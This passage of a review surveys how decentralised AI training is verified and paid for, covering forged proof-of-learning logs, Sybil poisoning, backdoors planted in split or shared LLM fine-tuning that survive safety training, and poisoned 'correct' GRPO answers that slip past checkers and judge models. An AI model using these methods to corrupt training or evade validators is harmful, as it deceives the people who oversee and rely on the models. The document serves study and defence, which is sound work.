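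The enclave guarantees that the formula runs correctly, but some of the inputs come from clients. The data factor is the logarithm of the number of examples, so a client can double its score by claiming a million examples instead of a thousand. The enclave checks that reports fall within an allowed range and agree with one another, but these checks may not catch a client that exaggerates consistently. Yune and Balan acknowledge that enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing. They list staking as a deterrent to false identities, but report no test in which one party ran many accounts.

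### Paying hundreds of people at once

Even with perfect scores, a contract can pay only so many people in one go. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024), in *EIP-7825*, proposed a cap of 16,777,216 gas for any single transaction on Ethereum, so that one transaction can't take up a whole block. The cap came into force in December 2025, in an upgrade called Fusaka. Sendros and colleagues measured the cost of paying N clients with public scores as

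82,253 + 60,738 × N gas

Under the cap, N can be at most 274, or 271 with hidden scores. Before the upgrade the limit was 492. Larger groups need several transactions. Paying 5,000 clients would take 19 transactions and about 305 million gas, more than five full blocks at the current limit of 60 million gas per block. It would cost about $359 at April 2026 prices, or 7 cents per client. That fee is small for a monthly payment but large for a training round that pays each client a few cents.

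Sendros and colleagues recommend moving large schemes to a layer-2 chain, which would make payments cheaper but wouldn't necessarily raise the limit. Base, one such chain, has adopted the same limit as Ethereum, according to its *Execution Engine* documentation page.

The figure of 274 may change, because most of the gas used per client goes to writing to storage, and Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will change gas prices. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim* that developers postponed the upgrade's trial on the Hoodi test network in October to investigate one of the price changes. The delay also removed a planned test of a 200-million-gas block limit. The trial will go ahead with the price changes intact, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*. A larger block would hold more payment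 transactions, but each transaction would still have to stay under the cap.

### A reward system with only unit tests

The *MAGNET* training network has a more elaborate design than the two contracts of Sendros and colleagues, but much less evidence supports it. Its reward code had passed its unit tests but had never been tested against hostile participants. Every ten minutes, the network divides a pool of tokens according to each machine's contribution score times a multiplier for its type. The multiplier is 1 for a machine that trains on graphics processors, 3 for one that also runs the network's automated research and 0.1 for a phone. Participants commit to results before revealing them, and a panel of "notaries", who post bonds, settles disputes.

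Its argument is that a participant stays honest if the part of its bond it would lose, plus the future rewards it would give up, is worth more than the gain from one successful fraud. Suppose the penalty is 10% of a 100-token bond and honest work earns 1 token per round. If a participant values each round's reward at 99% of the previous one's, the future rewards are worth 99 tokens, so cheating would cost 10 + 99 = 109 tokens.

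The 99 tokens matter only if the network can keep a cheater out. Someone who can return under a new name with a new bond loses only 10 tokens and a little time. *MAGNET* separately argues that using false identities to split work among several accounts earns nothing extra and requires more bonds. This argument covers a participant who runs many accounts at once, but not one who replaces an account after getting caught.

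Unit tests check that the code gives the expected output for inputs its programmers chose. They can confirm that the contract deducts 10% of a bond when the notaries tell it to, but they can't show whether the notaries would recognise fabricated work, the step that failed when Sendros and colleagues ran their contracts alongside real training.

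## Laboratory tests: proofs that training was done

MAGNET's notaries would have to recognise fabricated work. Repeating the work and comparing the results is the obvious check, but repeating a whole training run takes as much computation as the original, and two honest runs rarely end with exactly the same weights. Researchers have tried recomputing only parts of a run, giving several trainers the same job and examining only their disagreements, and attaching a cryptographic proof to the result.

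### Spot-checking a training log

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that trainers keep a log that others can partly recompute. They had in mind disputes over who trained a stolen model, and training runs that use strangers' machines. The procedure has four steps:

1. The trainer starts from random weights and saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, every k steps. The log also lists the examples for each step, with their hashes.
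2. A verifier tests whether the starting weights look like a genuine random draw.
3. For each epoch, or pass through the training data, the verifier finds the Q places where neighbouring checkpoints differ most.
4. At each of those places, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the k steps on the listed examples, and accepts if the result lands within a distance δ of the second checkpoint.

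The verifier needs the tolerance δ because graphics processors round slightly differently from one run to the next. Checking the largest changes between checkpoints should expose a forger who has somebody's finished model but not the path to it, because the forger must jump to the end at some point. If an epoch has 1,000 steps with a checkpoint every ten, and the verifier checks five of the intervals between checkpoints, it repeats 50 steps, or 5% of the work.

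These proofs depend on forgery taking at least as much work as training. Jia and colleagues argued that running training backwards from the finished model takes at least that much work. They also examined several other strategies, but did not prove that no easier one exists.

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published a way to forge these logs in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. The forger draws random starting weights from the required distribution and rearranges them so that the largest sits where the finished model has its largest weight, and so on. The weights still pass the statistical test but lie close to the finished model. The forger fills the gap with checkpoints less than δ apart and alters the training examples slightly until they barely move the weights. When the verifier repeats the steps between two checkpoints, the weights stay near the first,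 which is within δ of the second, so the check passes. Zhang and colleagues reported that in most of their settings the forged logs took less computation to produce than honest ones and could be reproduced more accurately.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with lenient verification settings. On a standard small-image dataset, Zhang and colleagues had put checkpoints 100 steps apart and allowed a 10% deviation. The attack failed when both numbers were cut by a factor of ten, and the verifier chooses both. Zhang and colleagues had also proposed training normally at first, then jumping to the finished model in one large step on doctored data. Neither team could get this to work. A small image contains 3,072 numbers, while one training step on Fang and colleagues' example network changes 270,000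 weights, so altering the image gives too little control over the step.

Fang and colleagues then presented attacks that work whatever settings the verifier chooses and take a fraction of the computation of the earlier ones. The attacks exploit the tolerance and the rule about the largest changes, which lets a forger decide which steps the verifier checks. In the example above, a forger could do 50 genuine steps per epoch and keep every fake change smaller than the genuine ones. The verifier would check only the genuine steps, and the forger would have done 5% of the training. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how deep learning behaves. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), a paper on the related problem of forged data records, points out that if one model can have two valid logs with different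 data, the log can't establish which examples trained it.

The most promising repair fixes the log before anyone knows which parts will face a check. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer put one hash, covering all of an epoch's checkpoints, on a shared ledger. The verifier then draws segments of the run at random, using randomness that didn't exist earlier, such as the hash of the next block. If a share s of the segments is fake, k draws catch at least one with a probability of at least

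1 − (1 − s)^k

If a trainer faked 20% of the run, ten draws catch it 89% of the time. The check also compares the error in each segment with how far the weights moved there. This should defeat Zhang and colleagues' closely spaced checkpoints, because a tiny step is allowed only a tiny error. The verifier has to keep the draws secret until the run is over. If it reveals a fixed total of ten during training, a trainer who has seen all ten knows that nobody will check the rest.

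Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 runs of three small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. It wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs. Each spot-check took under 1.5 seconds, but the verifier also trains a reference model for a separate statistical test, so verification takes 1.5–2.3 times as much computation as one retraining. The statistical test couldn't distinguish fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics from honest ones, so detection relied mainly on the spot-check. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the verifier is honest.

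Random checks work better against free-riders than against poisoners. Suppose a training run costs $100 in computing and pays $110, which the trainer forfeits if caught cheating. Faking 20% of the run saves $20, but a single random check gives a 20% chance of losing the $110, an expected loss of $22. A poisoner may need to corrupt only a few steps, and if one segment in 1,000 is bad, ten random checks miss it 99% of the time.

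### Settling a dispute between trainers

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, get rid of the tolerance altogether. Most of them work at Gensyn, the company behind Delphi. They adapted refereed delegation, a method that cryptographers had developed for ordinary programs, in which several parties run the same job and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. Suppose a client wants 8,000 training steps:

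1. The client publishes the starting weights, the data and the settings. Two trainers each run the job and send a hash of the finished model. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each trainer sends the hashes of 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
3. The trainers repeat those 400 steps with a checkpoint every 20 steps, and then repeat 20 steps with a checkpoint at each. This leaves a single step that both began from the same weights and ended with different ones.
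4. Both trainers repeat that step and send a hash for each operation in it, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
5. If they disagree about which operation it should be or what went into it, the referee can settle the matter from the published job and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee computes that one operation.

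Each trainer repeats 421 steps, about 5% of the job. Using 100 checkpoints at each level would cut this to about 1%, but would increase storage for a model with 8 billion parameters from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

If at least one trainer is honest, the referee accepts that trainer's result. If none is, the referee still accepts one of the wrong results, and if they all send the same wrong hash, there is no dispute to settle. One party with many accounts could therefore get a wrong result accepted by filling every place. If it owns 30 of 100 registered accounts and the client picks two at random, both belong to it 8.8% of the time. With three trainers, the chance that it owns all of them falls to 2.5%, but the bill rises by half. Arun and colleagues say that the method needs a varied pool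 of trainers who are unlikely to collude, and that how to pay them for running the job and taking part in disputes still has to be worked out. A trainer whose partner is known to be reliable would be tempted to ask that partner for the result instead of doing the training.

The method also needs honest trainers to get identical results down to the last bit, which ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Different graphics processors add in different orders, and without a fix the referee would call one of two honest trainers a cheat. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that forces the same order everywhere. It slows the work down by these amounts compared with standard software:

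| Model | Task | Small processor (T4, 16 GB) | Large processor (A100, 40 or 80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Running | 74% | 84% |
| | Training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Running | 218% | 58% |
| | Training | 374% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Running | – | 98% |
| | Fine-tuning | – | 126% |

Two trainers of the 1-billion-parameter model would together use about 3.3 times the computing of one ordinary run on the larger processor, and about 9.5 times on the smaller one. Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with an earlier method that calculates at higher precision and records its rounding. That method made training a 1.5-billion-parameter model take only 1.2–1.4 times as long, but it produced 18 MB of rounding records per step and relies on errors never growing beyond the extra digits.

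RepOps works only at 32-bit precision, which is slower and takes more memory than the lower precision common in modern training. It also covers only jobs that fit on a single processor, and large models need many processors. A smart contract could in principle be the referee, but Ethereum has no decimal arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues left building such a contract to future work.

### Proving the calculation itself

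A zero-knowledge proof of training needs only one trainer, and the verifier doesn't repeat any steps. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) defines it as a proof that a model came from running a prescribed algorithm on a dataset whose fingerprint the trainer has already published, without revealing the model or the data. Their system does this for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time.

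The trainer rewrites the calculation in whole numbers. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier confirm the sum without adding it up. In each round the verifier sends a random number, the trainer answers with a short formula, and the remaining sum halves, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. A trainer with a wrong total would have to guess the random numbers to pass the check. For functions that aren't sums, the trainer shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The trainer can derive the random numbers from hashes of the proof so far, so no verifier has to be online.

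Published systems can now handle language models, but mostly for fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved single fine-tuning steps, on one example each, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the same system again under its later name, VeriLoRA; Wang co-wrote both papers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) compresses the proofs of all the steps into one proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove the finished model's score but not the training steps.

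| Source | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One step, 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for fingerprints | 1.9–3.7 s |
| Xia and colleagues | One step, 7 billion, 64–2,048 tokens | 38–253 s | 12–40 s |
| Xia and colleagues | One step, 13 billion, 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 47 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step, model size not given, 2,048 tokens | 17–31 s | 0.008 s (0.18 s for a whole run) |
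| Liang and colleagues | Score on 512 tokens, 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on 512 tokens, 13 billion | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues found that proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as doing it. At the upper figure, 10,000 steps that take under four minutes would take 29 days to prove on one processor. Checking a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 12 to 40 seconds, compared with the 2.2 seconds Liao and colleagues had reported earlier. The 13-billion-parameter step didn't fit in the memory of a 40 GB processor.

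Full training, which changes every weight, takes even more computation to prove. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes of proving per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier, and say that proving every step for a large language model is impractical with current methods. Their own proving times cover the model's main operations, measured separately, not a complete proof.

It takes less computation to commit to every step and prove only a random few, and the formula from *SciCheck* applies again here. Xia and colleagues describe a system that does this with trusted hardware instead of proofs. It slowed training by 11–36% and stored 179–304 GB for every 2,048 examples used to train a 14-billion-parameter model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think governments could eventually check the largest training runs in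 a similar way. They estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months and slow training by less than 10%, and they list 13 problems to solve first. Nobody has yet demonstrated anything near that scale.

### What a correct proof leaves open

A proof covers only the exact statement in it. In Sendros and colleagues' system, for example, clients proved that they knew a number above the threshold, not that the number was their own score. Xia and colleagues found a similar gap in a public program for proving that a model had run. The program rejected truncated inputs and corrupted intermediate results, but still accepted the proof after they changed the model's weights. Even a sound proof that a large model ran can mislead, because a provider can choose weights that make a model with billions of parameters behave like a much smaller one.

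All three methods check that somebody carried out the agreed calculation, not that the data was accurate. The mislabelled prize message at the start illustrated this limit, which better engineering won't remove. If a spammer trains the filter on wrong labels but follows every instruction, the log still recomputes correctly, a second trainer gets the same weights, and a zero-knowledge proof passes.

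Checking the calculation does help when the client supplies the data. A trainer who adds examples containing the words "cobalt heron" ends up with different weights and loses the dispute, provided that the other trainer is honest. Federated learning lacks this protection because only the participant has the data needed to repeat the run. A zero-knowledge proof can keep the data hidden, but it only shows that the update came from whatever data the participant chose. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also ties the proof to a list of permitted sources, but somebody has to draw up the list and vouch for what is on it.

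A correct calculation also may not be worth paying for. Someone can train on a hundred obvious spam messages that the filter already classifies correctly, and prove it. Two accounts with copies of the same data can both submit valid proofs and both collect. Liang and colleagues' approach does measure results, because the trainer must commit to a model before seeing the test data. The model can stay private, and a contract wouldn't have to run it, which was the main expense in Harris and Waggoner's design. But the approach still relies on a judge, the auditor who chooses the test data, and Liang and colleagues assume that this auditor follows the rules. A model with a backdoor could pass this test as easily as one set by a sponsor.

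Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), who built Gauntlet, the scoring system on Bittensor, object to exact checking for a different reason. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, they point out that it leaves no room for a participant who improves on the recipe, for instance by training on more data than instructed. In *Verde*, that participant's weights would differ from everyone else's, so the referee would rule against the best trainer in the group. The referee would also rule against anyone who found a faster way to do the arithmetic, unless it gave identical results.

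The objection is strongest for open training runs, which are partly meant to get strangers to compete, and matters less to a client who wants one specific job done. *SciCheck* partly answers it by letting trainers experiment freely and publish the recipe they settle on, then checking their training against that recipe. In an open run, someone would still have to decide which published recipes deserved payment.

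## Laboratory tests: poisoning and free-riding in shared training

Most open schemes pay for results without checking how participants trained, and assume that an empty or harmful contribution will score badly. Researchers have tested this assumption by putting free-riders and poisoners among honest participants in controlled runs. The free-riders did little damage to the model but were hard to spot, and some of the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

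### Free-riders who resend old work

The simplest thing a free-rider can send is noise, which earned rewards late in training in Sendros and colleagues' simulation. In *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, Lin, Du and Liu (2019) studied a subtler method, in which the free-rider subtracts one round's shared model from the next and submits the difference. That difference is the average of all participants' updates from the previous round, so it looks like a real update.

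In one set of tests, 100 participants, one of them a free-rider, trained a small digit classifier. A standard detector learns to compress the updates and flags any that it reconstructs badly. It failed on a case that should have been easy. When the free-rider sent very small random numbers, the detector reconstructed that update better than any of the other 99. A second detector, which also measured how widely the values in each update were spread, picked out the lone free-rider even when it resent an earlier change with added noise. With 20 free-riders, though, no cut-off separated them cleanly from honest participants. The tests also assumed that free-riders cheat in every round and don't work together. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) instead measured how often a participant's weights change.

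Lin and colleagues expected a check on held-out data to miss resubmitted updates, because a model changes so little in one round that repeating the change does no visible harm. A scheme that pays for lower loss might even reward these updates, since repeating last round's change probably still improves the model a little. Lidin and colleagues explain that, to catch copied work, Gauntlet gives each participant a separate slice of data and checks whether the update lowers the loss more on that slice than on other data.

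Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, proved that training with free-riders can still converge to the model honest participants would have produced. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya add that the model's quality still suffers. In a paid scheme, the larger loss is probably the money paid to free-riders.

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) tested free-riders on a simulated blockchain. Twenty participants trained a tissue-image classifier for 50 rounds. Each published a hash of their update before showing the update to a few assigned peers, who compared its size and direction with those of other updates they held. Without free-riders, the model reached 77.59% accuracy.

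| What the four free-riders sent | Free-riders removed | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Their own earlier update, unchanged | 4 | 77.15% |
| A neighbour's update, unchanged | 4 | 77.65% |
| Their own earlier update, slightly altered | 2 | 74.93% |
| A neighbour's update, slightly altered | 0 | 77.20% |

Anyone can spot an exact copy on the ledger by its hash, but not an altered one. Abed and colleagues point out that the undetected copies did not measurably harm accuracy. If the system had paid everyone equally, however, those four free-riders would have collected a fifth of the money. Because updates stay hidden until all the hashes are submitted, such a copy most likely comes from another account with the same owner.

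### Outnumbering the honest participants

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that two false accounts can be enough to poison a shared model. Ten honest participants trained a digit classifier, each holding images of only one digit. The attacker's accounts held images of 1s labelled as 7s. One account made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

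Two accounts were enough because only one honest participant had any 1s. An attacker has to outnumber only the participants who hold data on the target. If three contributors to the spam filter receive mail in Welsh, four false accounts can probably control how it classifies Welsh mail. No honest participant has any data on "cobalt heron", so no honest update directly counteracts a backdoor that uses the phrase.

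FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, reduces the influence of participants whose updates resemble one another, because accounts with a shared goal push the model in the same direction. It held up against 990 hostile accounts with only ten honest ones, but did worst against a single attacker, whose updates resemble no one else's. Fung and colleagues also describe how two accounts can weaken the defence by adding the same random noise with opposite signs, which makes their updates look different but cancels out in the sum. The method also needs a server that sees every update and compares every pair, which takes about 500,000 comparisons per round for 1,000 participants. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) lists this as a limit on its scale and adapts the idea to training without a server.

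An older approach replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of a few extreme updates. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The trimmed mean, which *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses in its experiments, drops the highest and lowest few proposed changes to each weight and averages the rest.

Suppose three honest participants want to change a weight by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two hostile ones each send −3. The plain average is −0.6, but removing the two highest and two lowest values leaves 0.9. If the attacker opens two more accounts that also send −3, the middle of the seven values is −3, so the defence selects the attacker's value.

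Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, worked with up to 33% hostile accounts and failed above that, even though they gave it the exact number. Krum can also do badly with no attacker. In Abed and colleagues' test with unevenly distributed data, it reached 45.5% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for plain averaging, because it relied on one participant's data at a time. When four of the 20 participants reversed their updates, the trimmed mean and the plain average both reached about 68%, while Abed and colleagues' own system reached 77.2%.

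That system still worked with eight hostile participants out of 20. With ten, its accuracy fell to 13.2% because the peers compared each update with a mostly hostile group and rejected 96% of the honest updates.

A poisoner can also avoid rejection by submitting updates close to the average. One attack in the same study adds a small, calculated shift to the average honest update, and Abed and colleagues' system rejected none of the poisoned updates when data was unevenly distributed. These updates had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the group's typical direction, compared with 0.23 for honest ones. A contract that pays by similarity to the average, like Sendros and colleagues' first one, would pay the attacker about three times as much as an honest participant. However, the attacker must see every honest update, which Abed and colleagues' protocol doesn't allow, and four attackers barely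 lowered the model's accuracy.

Defences that need an honest majority are only as strong as the limit on how many accounts an attacker can open. In Onobhayedo and Oamen's design, each phone locks up a refundable $10, so an attacker would need to lock up $100,000 to match 10,000 honest phones. At 5% interest, that costs about $14 a day, plus the cost of passing the hardware check. Limiting the size of updates, as *Covenant-72B* (2026) does by scaling them to a median size, doesn't help because the limit applies to each account separately. The open training run described in *Agora* (2026) screens machines before they join, on the grounds that participation "cannot be unconditional".

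### Models split across strangers' machines

A large language model may not fit on one volunteer's machine, so some projects give each participant a few of its layers. Each participant passes intermediate results to the next, so one corrupt participant can spoil the work of everyone after it.

*SENTINEL* places trusted checkers between the layers. Each keeps a running average of recent results and flags workers whose output strays too far from it. The main test trained a 600-million-parameter model on 128 workers, in 16 groups of eight. Two workers in each group were hostile, with a quarter of the attackers active at a time. The most damaging attack raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76 without the checkers, but the loss was 3.81 with them. The checkers stopped the severe attacks but missed every worker that reversed the signs of some of the values sent back during training, a milder attack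 that left the final loss between 3.94 and 3.99. With a model of 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, they found 69% of the hostile workers.

These results assume that the checkers and the workers who hold the first and last layers are honest, that everyone behaves for the first 1,000 steps, and that fewer than half the workers in each group are hostile. The last condition is the hardest to guarantee in an open network. If 32 hostile workers among 128 are assigned to groups at random, each group has about an 11% chance of being at least half hostile, and the chance that at least one of the 16 groups is exceeds 80%. The experiment avoided this problem by placing exactly two hostile workers in each group. *SENTINEL* includes a formula for how many hostile workers random placement can safely tolerate, but for groups of this size, at 99% confidence, it gives a negative number.

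### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

All the attacks on split models in that test aimed to disrupt training. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, instead tried to plant a hidden behaviour. They split a 1-billion-parameter model among four participants, who trained it on financial conversations. The attacker held only the second quarter of the layers and never saw the model's input or output text. Before the run, the attacker worked out how those layers would have to change for the model to answer dangerous requests containing a secret word, then added that change gradually during training.

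The model's loss on held-out financial data barely changed. But the share of safe responses to dangerous requests fell from 80% to 6% when the requests contained the word. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the finished model extra safety training, the word still worked in more than 60% of cases. They did not test a defence. *SENTINEL*'s running average might miss the attack, because it adapts to gradual change and because nobody else in Ersoy and colleagues' setup held the same layers for comparison.

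Hidden behaviour can also spread between participants who hold complete models. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had 16 participants fine-tune models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on private data. Each participant traded small add-ons to the model with three neighbours and averaged the ones it received. One attacker trained an add-on to make the model refuse any request containing a secret word. After 24 rounds, the models of the attacker's neighbours refused 48–63% of requests with that word, although the neighbours had never trained on a poisoned example.

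The attack was not detectable from the loss on ordinary requests, which was within 0.011 of its value in runs that excluded the attacker. In two of the four settings, the loss was slightly lower with the attacker present. Biswas and colleagues don't report how the attacker's own add-on would have scored in a scheme that tests each update separately, but it may well have earned a reward because most of its training examples were genuine.

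In their defence, everyone who receives an add-on tests it by showing it an example of a refusal and counting how often it copies the example. The recipients then vote on whether to reject the add-on. A second test looks for a refusal that the add-on has memorised. Together the two tests caught every poisoned add-on, cut the attacker's success rate to at most 2.2% and rejected no more than 4.7% of honest add-ons. However, they made each run take three to four times as long, and they look only for refusals.

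The vote requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest, so two hostile neighbours out of three violate this condition. If four of the 16 participants were hostile and placed at random, nearly two honest participants on average would have mostly hostile neighbours. The second test is more robust because each participant makes that decision alone.

Studies disagree on whether poisoned behaviour survives later training. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, found that later training on clean data disabled the backdoors in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work in which the behaviour survived even when only 0.01–0.1% of the original data was poisoned. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had inserted it all at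 once, so how the backdoor is inserted may explain part of the disagreement.

Clean data from honest participants may not dilute the poison much. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attacker needs roughly the same number of bad examples however much clean data there is. If so, a rule that tolerates a small hostile share gives little protection in a very large run, where even a small share can contain enough bad examples.

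### Correct answers that teach something else

Reinforcement learning is now a common last stage of training for language models. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Participants only need to exchange text, so the method suits strangers with slow connections. It also seems hard to cheat, since the program compares answers with a known correct result. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially immune to poisoned human ratings because it uses none, but the paper assumes that one trusted party runs the training.

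*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) dropped that assumption. Four participants, one of them hostile, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. The attacker sent correct answers with extra text in the working. The checker gave them full marks, and because GRPO applies one score to the whole response, the honest models learned the extra text too.

| What the attacker wanted honest models to do | Result | Check on how likely each word was | Second model as judge |
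|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Write that 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% | Failed | Failed at first, but models later unlearned the error |
| Load an outsider's code library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The first defence assumes that everyone has the same model. Each participant checks whether every word in an incoming answer is among the model's 50 most likely words at that point. This check can't catch long answers that the model itself generated, and "5" is apparently likely enough after "2 + 2 =" to pass.

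The second defence uses a separate model with 14 billion parameters to check answers for malicious content. It let through 1.5% of the false sums and 3.75% of the inserted phrases, but it also rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions. A larger judge wasn't reliably better, as one with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the honest solutions but also 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who write their answers to fool the judge.

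Hiding the correct answers from participants doesn't help, because the attacker can generate many solutions and take the most common result. Lowering the attacker's share of the answers doesn't always help either. When participants chose their own questions, the false arithmetic spread almost as well with fewer hostile answers, because the attacker wrote every answer to the questions it picked.

### What the results mean for each kind of judge

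A sponsor's test set and a validator who scores by loss are the checks most vulnerable to hidden behaviour. Ersoy and colleagues found that the loss these checks would use hardly changed. The experiment with 2 + 2 = 5 shows that checking final answers has the same problem. Adding examples of the bad behaviour to the test would help only if the sponsor could guess what to look for.

Blagoev and colleagues ran the one direct trial of using the current model as judge. They had participants' own models vet incoming answers, and this performed poorly. They add that a participant who wants the most reward does best by accepting every answer.

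Judgement by other participants depends on an honest majority, but the votes can be made checkable. In Abed and colleagues' system, participants publish the measurements behind each vote, so anyone can recompute most of it. In runs with three, six and nine participants who voted against everybody, the system removed all of them and no honest participants. A scheme with staked validators could also publish its measurements, which would have exposed the voters who profit from voting no under Yu and colleagues' rules. Removing some cheats can help others, though. In a run with six dishonest voters and four poisoners, the system expelled the dishonest voters but also suspended four honest participants by mistake. The poisoners then made up four of the ten remaining participants, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

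Repeating the computation catches attacks that depart from the agreed steps. *PoTS* (2025) has an auditor repeat single training steps during the run and look for changes in the last layers, which it reports are the most sensitive to backdoors. Blagoev and colleagues expect that regenerating each answer exactly, with identical arithmetic and a public random seed, would block every answer the shared model didn't generate. They left this for later work, and it would fail where participants use different models.

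None of these experiments involved payments or stakes, or measured what the attacker spent. In November 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active system that paid people for decentralised reinforcement learning. A stake might have deterred the free-riders who submitted altered old updates, whom Abed and colleagues caught half the time, but not the copiers, whom they never caught. It could also have penalised honest participants. Abed and colleagues tested two earlier blockchain systems against five kinds of attack, with 16 honest participants each time. One system excluded 25 of those 80 honest participants at some point and the other excluded 42, while their own system suspended four. If exclusion had meant losing a deposit, about a third of the honest participants in one system and half in the other would have lost money because their data was unusual.

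## Live training runs open to anyone

Gauntlet, which Lidin and colleagues built on Bittensor, is the best-documented live system for paying strangers to train a language model. The team used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters in 2025 and one with 72 billion in 2026.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Each participant, or peer, trains the current model on some text. The peer compresses the resulting change to the model's parameters, called a pseudo-gradient, and uploads it to its own cloud storage during a short window at the end of the round.
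2. A validator runs quick checks on many peers and tests the updates of a few in depth.
3. The validator revises the scores and names the highest-scoring peers, 15 of them in the 2025 run.
4. All peers download the chosen updates, average them and apply the result, so that everyone starts the next round with the same model.
5. The validator periodically posts the scores to the blockchain, which pays the peers accordingly.

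The in-depth test measures

loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

where θ is the current model, Δ is the peer's update, β is a step size and L is the loss on a random sample of training text. If an update lowers the loss from 3.200 to 3.196, it scores 0.004. This is Abernethy and Frongillo's payment rule with fresh text in every round instead of a fixed hidden test set. Lidin and colleagues set β below the step size used in training, because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many.

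Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a peer that always works the same way, but the ranking of peers within a round is steadier. Gauntlet therefore feeds only the ranking of the tested peers into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that works much like chess ratings.

The rating alone wouldn't stop copying, because every peer can read every other peer's uploads. The validator therefore also runs the assigned-data check described earlier, and records +1 if an update helps more on the text assigned to that peer for the round than on other text, and −1 if it doesn't. It keeps a running average of these results:

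μ ← γ × μ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

A value of γ close to 1 makes the average change slowly. A peer that trains on its assigned text might pass 80% of the tests, for an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier does no better on its assigned text than on any other, so it passes about half the tests and averages about zero.

The quick checks catch peers whose updates are late, missing or in the wrong format, and peers whose copy of the model is out of step. To test whether a copy is in step, the validator takes two numbers that the peer sends from every block of its parameters and compares them with its own copy. In the 2025 run, every round moved each parameter up or down by the same fixed amount, so dividing the average difference by that amount gives a rough count of the rounds the peer is behind. The peer fails if this count exceeds three. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so eight in a row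 cut it to about a tenth.

### One strong entry or ten weak ones

A peer's score is μ times its rating, and its share of the pay is

(score − lowest score)² / (the sum of the same quantity over all peers)

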